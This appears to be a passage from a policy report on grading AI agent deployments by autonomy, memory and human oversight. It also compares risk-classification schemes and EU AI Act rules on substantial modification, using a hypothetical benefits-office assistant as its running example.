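The assessor chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold, T. In the first round the agent gets no help, and it is graded L5 if it reaches T on all the main tasks. Otherwise the assessor repeats the tasks, giving the approvals and rejections typical of an L4 user, then in the next round the feedback typical of an L3 user, and so on. The grade is the level with the least user involvement at which the agent reaches T. An assessor who already suspects a level can start there and move up or down to save rounds.

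This procedure mixes autonomy with competence. Suppose a badly built assistant sends benefit decisions without asking anyone and gets a third of them wrong. If T is 90%, it fails the first round and passes only once an officer starts correcting its work. It would then get a lower autonomy grade than an accurate assistant with the same permissions, even though both can send decisions without approval. Switching to a better model could likewise raise a system's grade even if its permissions stayed the same.

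Counting actions would be safer than counting successes. The assessor sets up a copy of the deployment with fictional claims, leaves every request for approval unanswered, and lists what the system still does, such as sending letters, changing records or stopping payments. The assessor can't get this list from the instructions alone because, as Reed and colleagues point out, the user of an agent sets the goal while the agent has "solution autonomy", the freedom to choose the means.

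To reproduce the grade, a second assessor would need the same claims, configuration and waiting time. Someone who tests version 3 for only an afternoon will wrongly conclude that it never acts alone, because the 48 hours have not run out. Models' behaviour also varies from run to run, so each claim should be run several times, and the grade should reflect the most autonomous behaviour observed. Different actions may need different grades, since an assistant could be free to send reminders but need approval for refusals.

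The record should also state who approves the work. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A system can therefore be graded L4 even if one program approves another's work and no person is involved.

### Grading memory

Version 1 of the benefits assistant has the same autonomy as version 0 but adds persistent memory, which none of the three autonomy scales measures.

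*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a risk framework developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework lists memory as one of an agent's four components, alongside the language model, the instructions and the tools, so an organisation can enter a memory risk in its risk register. But the definition covers a "memory or knowledge base", so it groups a shared library of statutes with stored remarks about an applicant. The framework distinguishes safer from riskier systems mainly by their capabilities, meaning the actions they can take, and it does not list memory as a capability.

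Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has published a report on agentic AI. Its concerns include purpose creep and data minimisation, according to Gillham and Luo (2026). Purpose creep occurs if a remark that an officer recorded for one claim influences another, while data minimisation concerns whether the assistant needed to keep the remark at all. These principles help an office decide what a memory should contain, but they are too general for an assessor to determine whether the memory has changed since approval.

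Five properties cover most of what matters, and each can have its own grade.

| Property | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Cleared when the session ends | Kept for a fixed period | Kept with no end date |
| Reach | Same session only | Later sessions of the same user and case | Other users or other cases |
| Writing | Only on a person's instruction | System proposes, a person confirms | System writes unprompted |
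| Influence | No effect on answers | Changes background information or wording | Can change a recommendation or action |
| Control | Staff can see and delete every entry | Staff can see or delete some entries | Staff can do neither |

Version 0 gets a 0 on every scale. Version 1 gets a 2 for reach, because a remark from one case can surface in another, and probably a 2 for writing. In version 2, the memory is unchanged but now feeds a recommendation on eligibility, so its influence rises to 2. An office that checked only the memory settings would miss this change.

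An assessor can test retention and reach by planting a fact. In one session, an officer mentions that a fictional applicant keeps bees in a rented orchard. The assessor then asks about the applicant in a new session, from a colleague's account, in an unrelated case, and after the stated deletion date. An assistant can use a stored remark without reciting it, so as well as asking directly, it is worth setting a task where the fact would matter, such as a question about self-employed income. If the retention period is a year, the assessor may have to rely on the written setting and should mark that grade as untested.

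To test writing, the assessor copies the memory, holds an ordinary conversation in which nobody asks the assistant to remember anything, and then compares the memory with the copy. To test control, the assessor asks a member of staff to find and delete everything about the beekeeper, then repeats the first test. Deletion can fail unnoticed because the assistant may have written a summary that still contains the deleted fact.

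To measure how much a remark in memory influences the assistant's recommendation, the assessor runs the same claim many times with an empty memory and many times with one remark added, such as that the applicant lives with a partner. The remark's influence is |p₁ − p₀|, where p₀ is the share of runs that recommend approval with an empty memory and p₁ is the share with the remark. If the assistant recommends approval in 18 of 20 runs without the remark and 11 of 20 with it, the influence is |0.55 − 0.90| = 0.35. If the remark had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

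Small effects take many runs to detect. An assessor would need almost 700 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%. The result applies only to the remark and claim tested. A low score for a remark about a partner doesn't rule out a large effect from one about late paperwork. The assessor should therefore choose the remarks that could do most harm and keep the list for whoever repeats the test.

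### The right to intervene and the means to use it

Approvals often describe human oversight with one of three phrases, which *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines. With a *human in command*, people keep ultimate authority over the system. A *human in the loop* takes an active part in its decisions in real time. A *human on the loop* monitors a system that operates independently and steps in when something unusual happens. The paper recommends human-on-the-loop oversight only for low-risk systems.

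The phrases work poorly as grades because their meanings vary and overlap. In *Recursive Governance*, human-on-the-loop means that each action waits for a set period, during which someone can stop it. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate the same phrase with a system that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes on only those it cannot handle. That system would be grade 4 on the *Recursive Governance* scale, where no one reviews routine actions. An approval that specifies a human on the loop could therefore mean that an officer has two days to stop each decision, or that no officer ever sees most decisions. The other two phrases overlap, since Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate both with a researcher who reviews the AI's output.

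All three phrases mainly describe a person's position, not whether that person can do anything useful there. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. An assessor can grade oversight by scoring four conditions separately: the right to intervene, and the time, information and skill to use that right. A condition scores 0 if it is missing, 1 if it holds on an ordinary day, and 2 if it also holds when the office is busy or the case is unusual.

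The right to intervene is the easiest to test. An officer objects to a fictional decision, and the assessor checks that the letter is not sent. The right also depends on how the workplace treats objections. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe authority as the independence to question and challenge the AI's outputs. An officer who has to justify every objection to a manager has less authority than the software permissions suggest.

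Suppose version 3 puts 40 decisions in an officer's queue on Monday morning, and a proper check of each takes 25 minutes. The officer needs 16 hours and 40 minutes, but two working days of seven and a half hours provide only 15 hours, even if the officer does nothing else. If the same batch arrives late on Friday afternoon, the officer has the same right to object but almost no working time to check the decisions, because the 48 hours run out on Sunday.

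EASA's definition of explainability is a good standard for the information an officer receives. Under that definition, the information must be understandable, reliable and relevant, with the right level of detail and at the right time. The assistant's account of its reasoning is not reliable enough. Reed and colleagues note that a language model will produce a plausible explanation when asked, but that the explanation need not be true. An officer therefore needs the payslips and the text of the rule. The assessor can show an independent expert exactly what the officer sees and check whether the expert can tell a right recommendation from a wrong one.

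Skill is harder to isolate, because an officer can miss an error for any of these reasons. One method is to plant the same number of comparable wrong recommendations in two sets of files. Officers check one set with unlimited time and the other during a normal week. If they catch nine errors out of ten without time pressure and four out of ten with it, they have the skill but lack the time. If they catch four both times, and the expert found the files sufficient, they need training. Their everyday checking may be worse than their test results, especially after months of seeing few errors.

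The record should keep the four grades separate, because a high grade on one doesn't make up for a low grade on another. For example, giving a reviewer ten hours per file doesn't help if the reviewer cannot stop the letter.

Software can also do part of the oversight. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two such arrangements in EASA's proposal. In "remote oversight", a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, and in "delegated oversight", an independent system emulates a watchful human. The post reports that EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight, which is a generous reading in the case of delegated oversight. Such a monitor may well be faster and more consistent than an officer, but recording it as a human check would hide the fact that no person is watching.

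### Fixed categories or tracked positions

A grade describes a deployment on the day of the test. In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) argue that fixed categories such as risk tiers and autonomy levels are insufficient for agents, because a system can change substantially without any event that would prompt someone to reclassify it. Their examples include credit-scoring tools that lenders classified as decision support. Human reviewers increasingly deferred to the scores, until the tools were in effect making the decisions.

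They also object that a single label merges questions that different people need answered. A lawyer wants to know who is responsible when something goes wrong, and an engineer wants to know how independently the system runs, but neither can learn this from the label "high-risk".

Their alternative is to track a system's position on three dimensions. *Decision authority* is how decision-making power is divided between people and the system, *process autonomy* is how far the system runs without human intervention, and *accountability* is how responsibility is distributed. In their example, a city uses an AI system to dispatch ambulances and other emergency services. At first, people make most of the decisions and responsibility is clear. As the city relies on the system more, the system does more in real time, and responsibility spreads across dispatchers, developers and city managers.

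Some points on these dimensions act as thresholds, such as when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples, or when a system moves from recommending to deciding. When a system crosses a threshold, its oversight should change, for example from individual checks to statistical audits. Engin and Hand would keep the EU's risk classes to set minimum requirements, and use a system's tracked positions on the dimensions to adjust oversight within each class. They also warn against thresholds that move so often that nobody knows which rules apply.

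They compare this with body mass index, where doctors combine height and weight and use cutoffs of 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese". The proposal's greatest weakness is that no comparable instrument exists for measuring decision authority, whereas any two nurses with a tape measure and scales will get nearly the same result for body mass index.

Khoo and colleagues find the approach conceptually appealing but briefly object that it depends on quantifying the dimensions accurately and calibrating the thresholds, which they consider hard to do in practice. Engin and Hand acknowledge that measurement and standardisation remain a challenge, but they suggest some indicators, including how often clinicians override a diagnostic system, how the system responds to unexpected inputs, and how departments hand over responsibility for it.

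If the override rate falls from 12% to 3%, the system may have improved, or the clinicians may have stopped reading its results. Even an accurate rate may therefore not show who is making the decisions. Planted errors can help separate the two explanations, because clinicians who still read the results will catch most of them. Much of the measurement needs no fine scale, such as recording yes or no for whether a letter goes out when nobody responds.

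The objection is harder to answer for the thresholds. No test can determine how many missed errors should lead to a deployment losing its approval, because that depends on how much harm the organisation will accept. A fixed category relies on the same kind of judgement, but a legislator has already made it for everyone, which makes the category easier to administer, though slower to correct.

Khoo and colleagues prefer to list an agent's capabilities, which are easier to verify. Their list would detect the change to version 3, because it includes the ability to send official communications to outsiders without human oversight. It would not detect officers accepting every recommendation from version 2 unread, because the assistant's capabilities have not changed. Engin and Hand's authority dimension covers that case, provided the office tests its officers. Neither approach captures the step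 from version 0 to version 1 well, because both the capability list and the three dimensions leave out memory. Engin and Hand allow for more dimensions, and memory should be the first one added for agents.

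## How are the grades combined into a risk class?

To choose a risk class from a deployment's grades for autonomy, memory and oversight, an office has to decide how far a good grade on one can make up for a bad grade on another. Regulators and researchers have tried a table, a points questionnaire, a written judgement and a formula.

### A table for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a table in 2014 for classifying software that is a medical device in its own right. The rows describe how serious the patient's condition is, and the columns describe how much weight the software's output carries in the medical decision. Each combination of row and column gives a risk category, of which IV is the highest.

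| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Output that treats or diagnoses leads to action immediately or soon. Output that drives clinical management guides the next step, for example by sorting patients by urgency. Output that informs clinical management only gives the doctor background. Software that reads a brain scan to choose the treatment for an acute stroke is in Category IV. If it only compiled treatment options for the same patients, it would be in Category II.

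A benefits office could borrow the table and count the loss of a benefit as a serious condition. Version 0 of the assistant would then inform the decision (Category I), version 2 would drive it (Category II), and version 3 would make it (Category III). The table separates versions 2 and 3, which the EU's purpose test puts in the same class.

Simple addition produces all nine cells. If the rows and columns are each numbered from 3 down to 1, a cell's category is the sum of its row and column numbers minus 2, with a result of 0 counted as Category I. A less serious condition can therefore offset a more significant output. Software that diagnoses a non-serious condition ends up in the same category as software that informs care for a critical one. The regulators made no exceptions to this pattern, although an advantage of a table over a formula is that they could have made one by changing a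 single cell.

Tables also get unwieldy with more dimensions, because someone has to justify every cell. Five autonomy grades would turn these 9 cells into 45, and three grades for the reach of a system's memory would turn those into 135.

### A points questionnaire in Canada

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, when they automate administrative decisions. The version dated 28 May 2026 has 65 risk questions in six areas.

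| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The points from these answers make up the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultations, audit trails, privacy safeguards and ways for people to challenge a decision. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise, the raw score is unchanged. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that.

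Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a system's level determines which duties apply. Peer review and public notice are required only at Level II and above. Systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Version 3 of the benefits assistant would therefore be acceptable at Level II but not at Level III.

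The mitigation discount can change which requirements apply to a system. Suppose a system has a raw score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd takes it past the 80% mark for mitigation, which cuts its score to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, and drops it to Level II. That extra point could come from a better consultation, and it would remove the requirement for a human decision-maker even though a consultation can't do that person's job. Carrying out the measures that a level requires does not lower the level, so the department would need to complete a new assessment to get Level II.

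A department can also get a lower score by knowing less about its system, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that knows everything about its system might score 88 points, or 52%. Another department with the same system might not know the answers to questions worth six of those points, perhaps because the supplier won't explain how the algorithm learns. It would score 82, or 49%, and fall into Level II. A more cautious rule would require the highest-scoring option until the supplier explains.

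### A judgement of materiality

Financial regulators mostly leave combining the criteria to institutions. They expect an institution to judge a system's materiality, which is roughly how much is at stake if the system goes wrong, and to match its controls to that judgement.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final AI risk management guidelines on 7 October 2026, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Institutions should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. MAS plans to consult the sector in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

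The draft from November 2025 named three dimensions of materiality: impact, complexity and reliance. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) reproduces the regulator's announcement. According to Waystone's *Consultation*, a compliance firm's summary, impact covers effects on customers, operations and compliance, while complexity includes opaque models and problems with data. Reliance is how much the institution depends on the AI for critical decisions and customer outcomes. The materiality judgement determines how explainable a system has to be, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary.

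Reliance is useful for detecting drift because it rises when staff check the AI less, so an honest reassessment would then raise the system's materiality. According to Sanganeria's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, institutions would also assess materiality under the draft both before controls (inherent materiality) and after them (residual materiality). The gap between the two shows how much the lower rating depends on the controls. If a bank rates a system "high" before controls and "low" after them, a neglected human check could leave it with a high-risk system.

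When MAS issued the guidelines, it said that respondents to the consultation had strongly supported a risk-proportionate approach. But ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, objected that the draft did not apply proportionality consistently.

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other federal agencies. The new guidance bases a model's materiality on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of the loan portfolio, for example. Purpose is qualitative, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others.

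The bank then considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, assumptions and data. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The Federal Reserve also warns that a sound and accurate model can still carry high risk if people misuse it.

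This guidance wouldn't help a bank classify an assistant like version 3, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It is also non-binding and mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Two other documents partly fill the gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has a framework for examiners that covers agents in areas such as lending and payments and gives an illustrative method for sorting them into risk tiers (OCC, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published a playbook with its own tiers in September, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

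Assessors who use judgement can consider facts that no questionnaire covers, but their ratings are hard to reproduce. The Federal Reserve accepts that similar models may present different risks at two banks. This is reasonable, since one bank may use its model on a much larger portfolio. But it also means an outsider who sees different ratings can't easily tell whether the risks differ or one assessor was lenient.

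### A formula for agents

*Recursive Governance* proposes a materiality score for a bank's AI agents that two assessors can reproduce if they agree on the inputs:

R = α × (I × A) + (1 − α) × T

- **I**, the impact score, runs from 1 to 10 and measures the worst financial or operational harm that a wrong or manipulated output could cause. Looking up information with no further action scores 1. Recommendations to a person who makes consequential decisions score 5. Direct write access to a trading or credit system, with no human confirmation, scores 10.
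- **A**, the autonomy score, runs from 1 to 5 and is the grade for when a person reviews the agent's actions.
- **T**, the tool score, adds up weights for the tools the agent has, whether or not it uses them. A tool weighs 0.5 if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones, such as wire transfers. T stops at 20.
- **α** sets the balance between the two parts of the formula. The paper uses 0.6.

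The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. An agent is in Tier 1, the highest-risk tier, if it scores at least 28.5 (75% of the maximum). It is in Tier 2 if it scores at least 15.2 (40%) but less than 28.5, and in Tier 3 if it scores lower. Tier 1 agents must pass tests with malicious prompts and extreme tool inputs before they can run, while Tier 3 agents need only checks on the distribution of their outputs.

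The cap on T prevents a long list of harmless tools from inflating the score. The paper's example is a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Simply adding its tool weights to I × A would give 32, close to the scores of far more dangerous agents. With the cap and the blend, it scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3.

We can score the benefits assistant the same way, with some assumptions. Version 0 gets an impact of 2, slightly above the minimum, because officers use what it finds to decide claims. Its autonomy is 1, and its only tool searches internal copies of laws and guidance. Version 3 gets an impact of 9 because a wrong refusal can leave a family without income, although an officer still has a chance to stop it. Its autonomy is 2, the grade for actions that execute after a timeout. Its four tools search the law (weight 0.5), read case files (0.5), draft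 letters (2.5) and send decisions (5), for a total weight of 8.5.

| | I | A | T | Calculation | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Version 3 | 9 | 2 | 8.5 | 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 8.5 | 14.2 | 3 |
| Version 3 with maximum impact | 10 | 2 | 8.5 | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 8.5 | 15.4 | 2 |

The score rises tenfold from version 0 to version 3, but the tier stays the same, so an assistant that can refuse benefits without anyone reading the refusal would get the lightest tests in the scheme. Rebalancing the formula hardly helps, because if the tier boundaries stay at 40% and 75% of the maximum, version 3 with an impact of 9 remains in Tier 3 for every α above 0.2.

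This happens because the formula multiplies impact by autonomy. If a person approves every action, A is 1, and even an agent with the maximum impact and tool scores gets only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which is Tier 3. An agent whose logs a person reads once a day has an A of 3 and can score at most 26, so it can never reach Tier 1, however much harm it could do. The formula therefore gives the human check far more influence than the EU test does. If officers approve everything without reading it, A is still recorded as 1 and the score stays the same.

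The score does not account for memory. Version 1 differs from version 0 only in remembering applicants, so both score 1.4 on the same inputs. Counting the memory as a tool that makes reversible changes would add one point.

The paper applies the formula to 17 simulated bank agents and places 4 in Tier 1, 6 in Tier 2 and 7 in Tier 3. This demonstrates the arithmetic, but it can't show that the tiers match the harm real agents cause. The cap of 20 was chosen for the simulation, and the paper says a real bank would need to calibrate it.

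### Averages and the highest grade

Averaging the grades can make a serious weakness look minor. Human oversight, for example, has four grades. In version 3, an officer may get the top grade of 2 for the right to intervene, for information and for skill, but a 0 for time, because 40 decisions are too many to check before they go out. The average is still 1.5 out of 2, even though the officer cannot finish the checks.

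Adding up points has the same effect. On the Canadian questionnaire, a system that scores the maximum for both impact and decision has 60 points, or 36% of the total. With no other points, it would be at Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. A real system would score some points in other areas, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III. Questions about data are worth more points than questions about what the system can do to people.

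An office can average the grades or let the worst one decide the class. Suppose it grades possible harm, autonomy, memory and weakness of oversight from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst. A deployment with a 4 for harm and 1 for everything else averages 1.75, the same as one with grades of 2, 2, 2 and 1. Rounding the average puts both in class 2, while using the worst grade puts the first in class 4 and the second in class 2.

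But taking the highest grade puts many deployments in the top class. Of the 256 possible combinations of grades on the four dimensions, it puts 175 (68%) in class 4, while rounding the average puts 15 there. Real deployments won't be spread evenly over these combinations, but even if only a tenth got a 4 on each dimension, and the grades were independent, 34% would be in the top class. A fifth dimension would raise that to 41%. Adding a criterion can move deployments into the top class but never out of it, and an office with too few reviewers may review everything in that class badly.

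It also gives the people responsible for a deployment less reason to improve it. Once the deployment has a 4 for harm, limiting its memory no longer changes its class.

Some existing rules use the highest grade, but only in certain cases. The medical regulators put software meant for several conditions in the highest category that any of those uses would get. For US banks, either high exposure or an important purpose is enough to justify closer oversight. The EU's rule on profiling works similarly.

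The benefits office could compromise by using a score for most deployments and writing down a few facts that set a minimum class regardless of the score. One fact could be that an adverse decision can go out before anyone has read it. Version 3 would then be in at least Tier 2, and nobody would have to argue about whether its impact is 9 or 10. The list of facts has to stay short, though, or it will fill the upper tiers just as the highest-grade rule does.

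### Designing systems around the boundary

Any scheme with risk classes gives people a reason to stay just below a boundary. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that this is a structural failure of risk-based regulation. Companies learn which features trigger stricter duties, then split systems into modules, rebrand them or shift functions to other organisations, while the harm stays the same or moves to where it gets less scrutiny. Paz thinks finer categories and better metrics will not solve this, because risk arises from how companies, users and rules interact and is not a fixed property of a system. Paz recommends that regulators treat each rule as an intervention, simulate how people might adapt to it, and revise it as they learn.

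Paz presents no data on how often this happens, but it could easily happen under the formula. Version 3 with an impact of 10 scores 15.4, which puts it in Tier 2. The supplier could split it into two agents. One searches the law, reads the file and drafts the letter, so its tool score is 3.5. The other only sends the decision and has a tool score of 5. Even if both keep an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 2, they score 13.4 and 14.0, which puts both in Tier 3, although the applicant still gets the same letter at the same time.

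*Recursive Governance* records which agents depend on one another and blocks an agent if one it depends on fails a test, but the dependency doesn't raise either agent's tier. Scoring linked agents as one system would close this loophole. The European Commission's draft guidelines similarly judge linked components together. So Paz goes too far in suggesting that better rules can't help, although people will look for another loophole once this one is closed.

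The inputs also leave room for bias. The owner of the business line assigns the impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. In the simulated inventory, an agent that reports the bank's capital has an impact score of 10 and an overall score of 29.0, just inside Tier 1. If its owner argued successfully for an impact score of 9, the overall score would fall to 26.6 and the agent would avoid the Tier 1 tests. The owner could make that argument honestly, because reasonable people can disagree about one point out of ten.

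Canada is a better place to look for actual gaming because departments must publish their assessments. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a claims workload give a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. This puts the system at Level I, which requires no peer review or public notice. The results do not include the questionnaire version, which determines how close the score is to Level II. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier version had a maximum of 126 raw points, so a score of 30 would be 24%, three points short of Level II. With the current maximum of 169, it would be 18%, 14 points short.

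The results contain no sign of gaming. The mitigation score is below 80% on either version's scale, so the department did not get the discount, and at Level I it did not need it. The low level is also plausible for a tool that mainly sets priorities among claims. But a single assessment can't show whether the department gamed it, because a score of 30 looks the same whether the answers were honest or shaded.

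A more informative test would compare all the published assessments. If departments adjust their answers to get a lower risk level, more scores should fall just below 25%, 50% and 75% than just above. A cluster of mitigation scores just over 80% would also be suspicious, especially among systems that the discount moved down a level. The comparison would need to account for which version of the questionnaire each assessment used, because both the criteria and the scoring have changed, as World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes.

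An organisation can run a smaller version of this test on its own deployments by having a second assessor rescore a sample of files without knowing the original scores or which team stands to gain. If the second scores are higher about as often as they are lower, the assessors simply disagree. If they are mostly higher, and the gap is widest for systems just below a boundary, the original assessors were probably aiming for the lower class.

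## When does a change require a new approval?

Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment only if it is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) sets two conditions for this, once the system is on the market or in use. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment. Second, the change has at least one of two effects:

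- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, data governance and human oversight.
- It alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Version 3 of the benefits assistant would probably meet the second condition by affecting compliance, because its 48-hour rule means the provider would have to show again that people can oversee the system effectively. Adapting version 2 to assess asylum applications would instead change the system's purpose.

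The compliance trigger is hard to apply because a provider often can't know whether a change affects compliance without doing much of the testing that a new assessment would involve. Recital 128 of the Act suggests acting sooner, calling for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them, so a provider could insist on the articles' narrower wording. If the change then turned out to affect compliance, the provider would have been running an unassessed system.

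The concept comes from EU product-safety law, as Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe). Under the Commission's 2022 guide to product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. If authorities apply this approach to AI, a second assessment could be much shorter than the first.

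Schnurr recommends keeping routine updates outside the rule, which would suit companies that update their products often. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, although he takes full responsibility for its content.

The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification among its plans for 2026, but they were still forthcoming when Schnurr's paper came out in June. Article 96 requires the Commission to write them but sets no deadline, so providers may have to interpret the definition themselves when the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

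The substantial modification test also determines when older systems lose their transitional relief, because under Recital 177 a significant change in design is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning for changes in the first one. Under *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed these changes during the first assessment.

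Suppose one eligibility tool adjusts itself every night from officers' corrections, while another stays fixed until its provider retrains it each January. The exception in Article 43 covers only the first tool, because only that one continues to learn. The January retraining can still avoid a new assessment, because the general definition excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned.

But the definition does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A provider might write "we will update the model periodically" in its file and argue that it had planned the retraining. Authorities should ask for documented, tested limits both from providers whose models make small nightly adjustments and from those who replace the whole model. It would make little sense to ask less of a provider making the larger change.

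Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but leaves fewer changes to reassess later, including changes made by customers.

### Who carries out the new assessment

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including public benefits and employment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The provider of an eligibility tool therefore decides whether a change is substantial and, if it is, repeats the assessment. An authority may inspect the result later, but nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

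The exception is biometrics, where the provider must sometimes use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which may also involve a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas by delegated act.

Under Article 43, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if it stays with its current deployer. A provider therefore cannot avoid the assessment by calling a major redesign a service for an existing customer. The provider can still call the redesign routine, and has a financial reason to do so when it is unclear whether the change is substantial.

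### When a deployer becomes the provider

Customers change AI systems too. Under *Article 25* of the Act, a deployer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

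Suppose the benefits office buys version 0, connects it to the case files and rewrites the system prompt so that it recommends whether to find applicants eligible. This change of purpose makes the office the provider of a high-risk system. It now has to complete a conformity assessment for software it did not build, including a model whose training it knows little about.

The original supplier is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Schnurr wrote in June that the extent of this help was still undecided. The July amendments partly settle this by requiring the supplier, where relevant, to hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

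The supplier owes none of this help under Article 25(2) if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the contract could therefore leave the office with all of a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to fulfil them. Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the necessary information and access. It has no matching exemption, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether a supplier exempt under Article 25(2) could still owe help under Article 25(4).

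Schnurr also finds no direct duty for the office to tell the original supplier about the modification. A supplier that sells online access to its system may not know what its customers have built with it.

### Monitoring between assessments

A system can also become less suitable without anyone modifying it. For example, a new law could bring many self-employed people into a benefits scheme whose eligibility tool had mostly processed claims from employees. There is no substantial modification because the provider has changed nothing, so the Act relies on monitoring to find such problems.

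Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a post-market monitoring plan. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. The Commission must publish guidance, including a template for the plan, by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III systems.

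*Article 26* of the Act sets the deployer's duties. Deployers must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider
- keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise

If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

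Before first using most Annex III systems, public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. The deployer must update this information if it considers that any element has changed or is out of date, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act.

A benefits office that cut its reviewers from ten to three would have to update its description. If all ten stayed but stopped opening the files, the written description could stay the same, and the office would have to update it only if the office itself considered that something had changed.

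### Five changes to a recruiting tool

Schnurr illustrates the rules with a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed it for ranking candidates against a defined competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. In the main case, the retailer starts using it to evaluate employees for promotion, adds performance reviews and attendance records, and has it analyse videos from candidates. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification if the vendor did not anticipate it in the first assessment. He does not decide whether four smaller changes would also qualify, but the wording of the Act suggests probable answers.

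| Change | Made by | Substantial? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Retailer | Very likely | New purpose, data and functions |
| Screening applicants for every job in the company | Retailer | Probably | Whether the assessed purpose covered only entry-level jobs |
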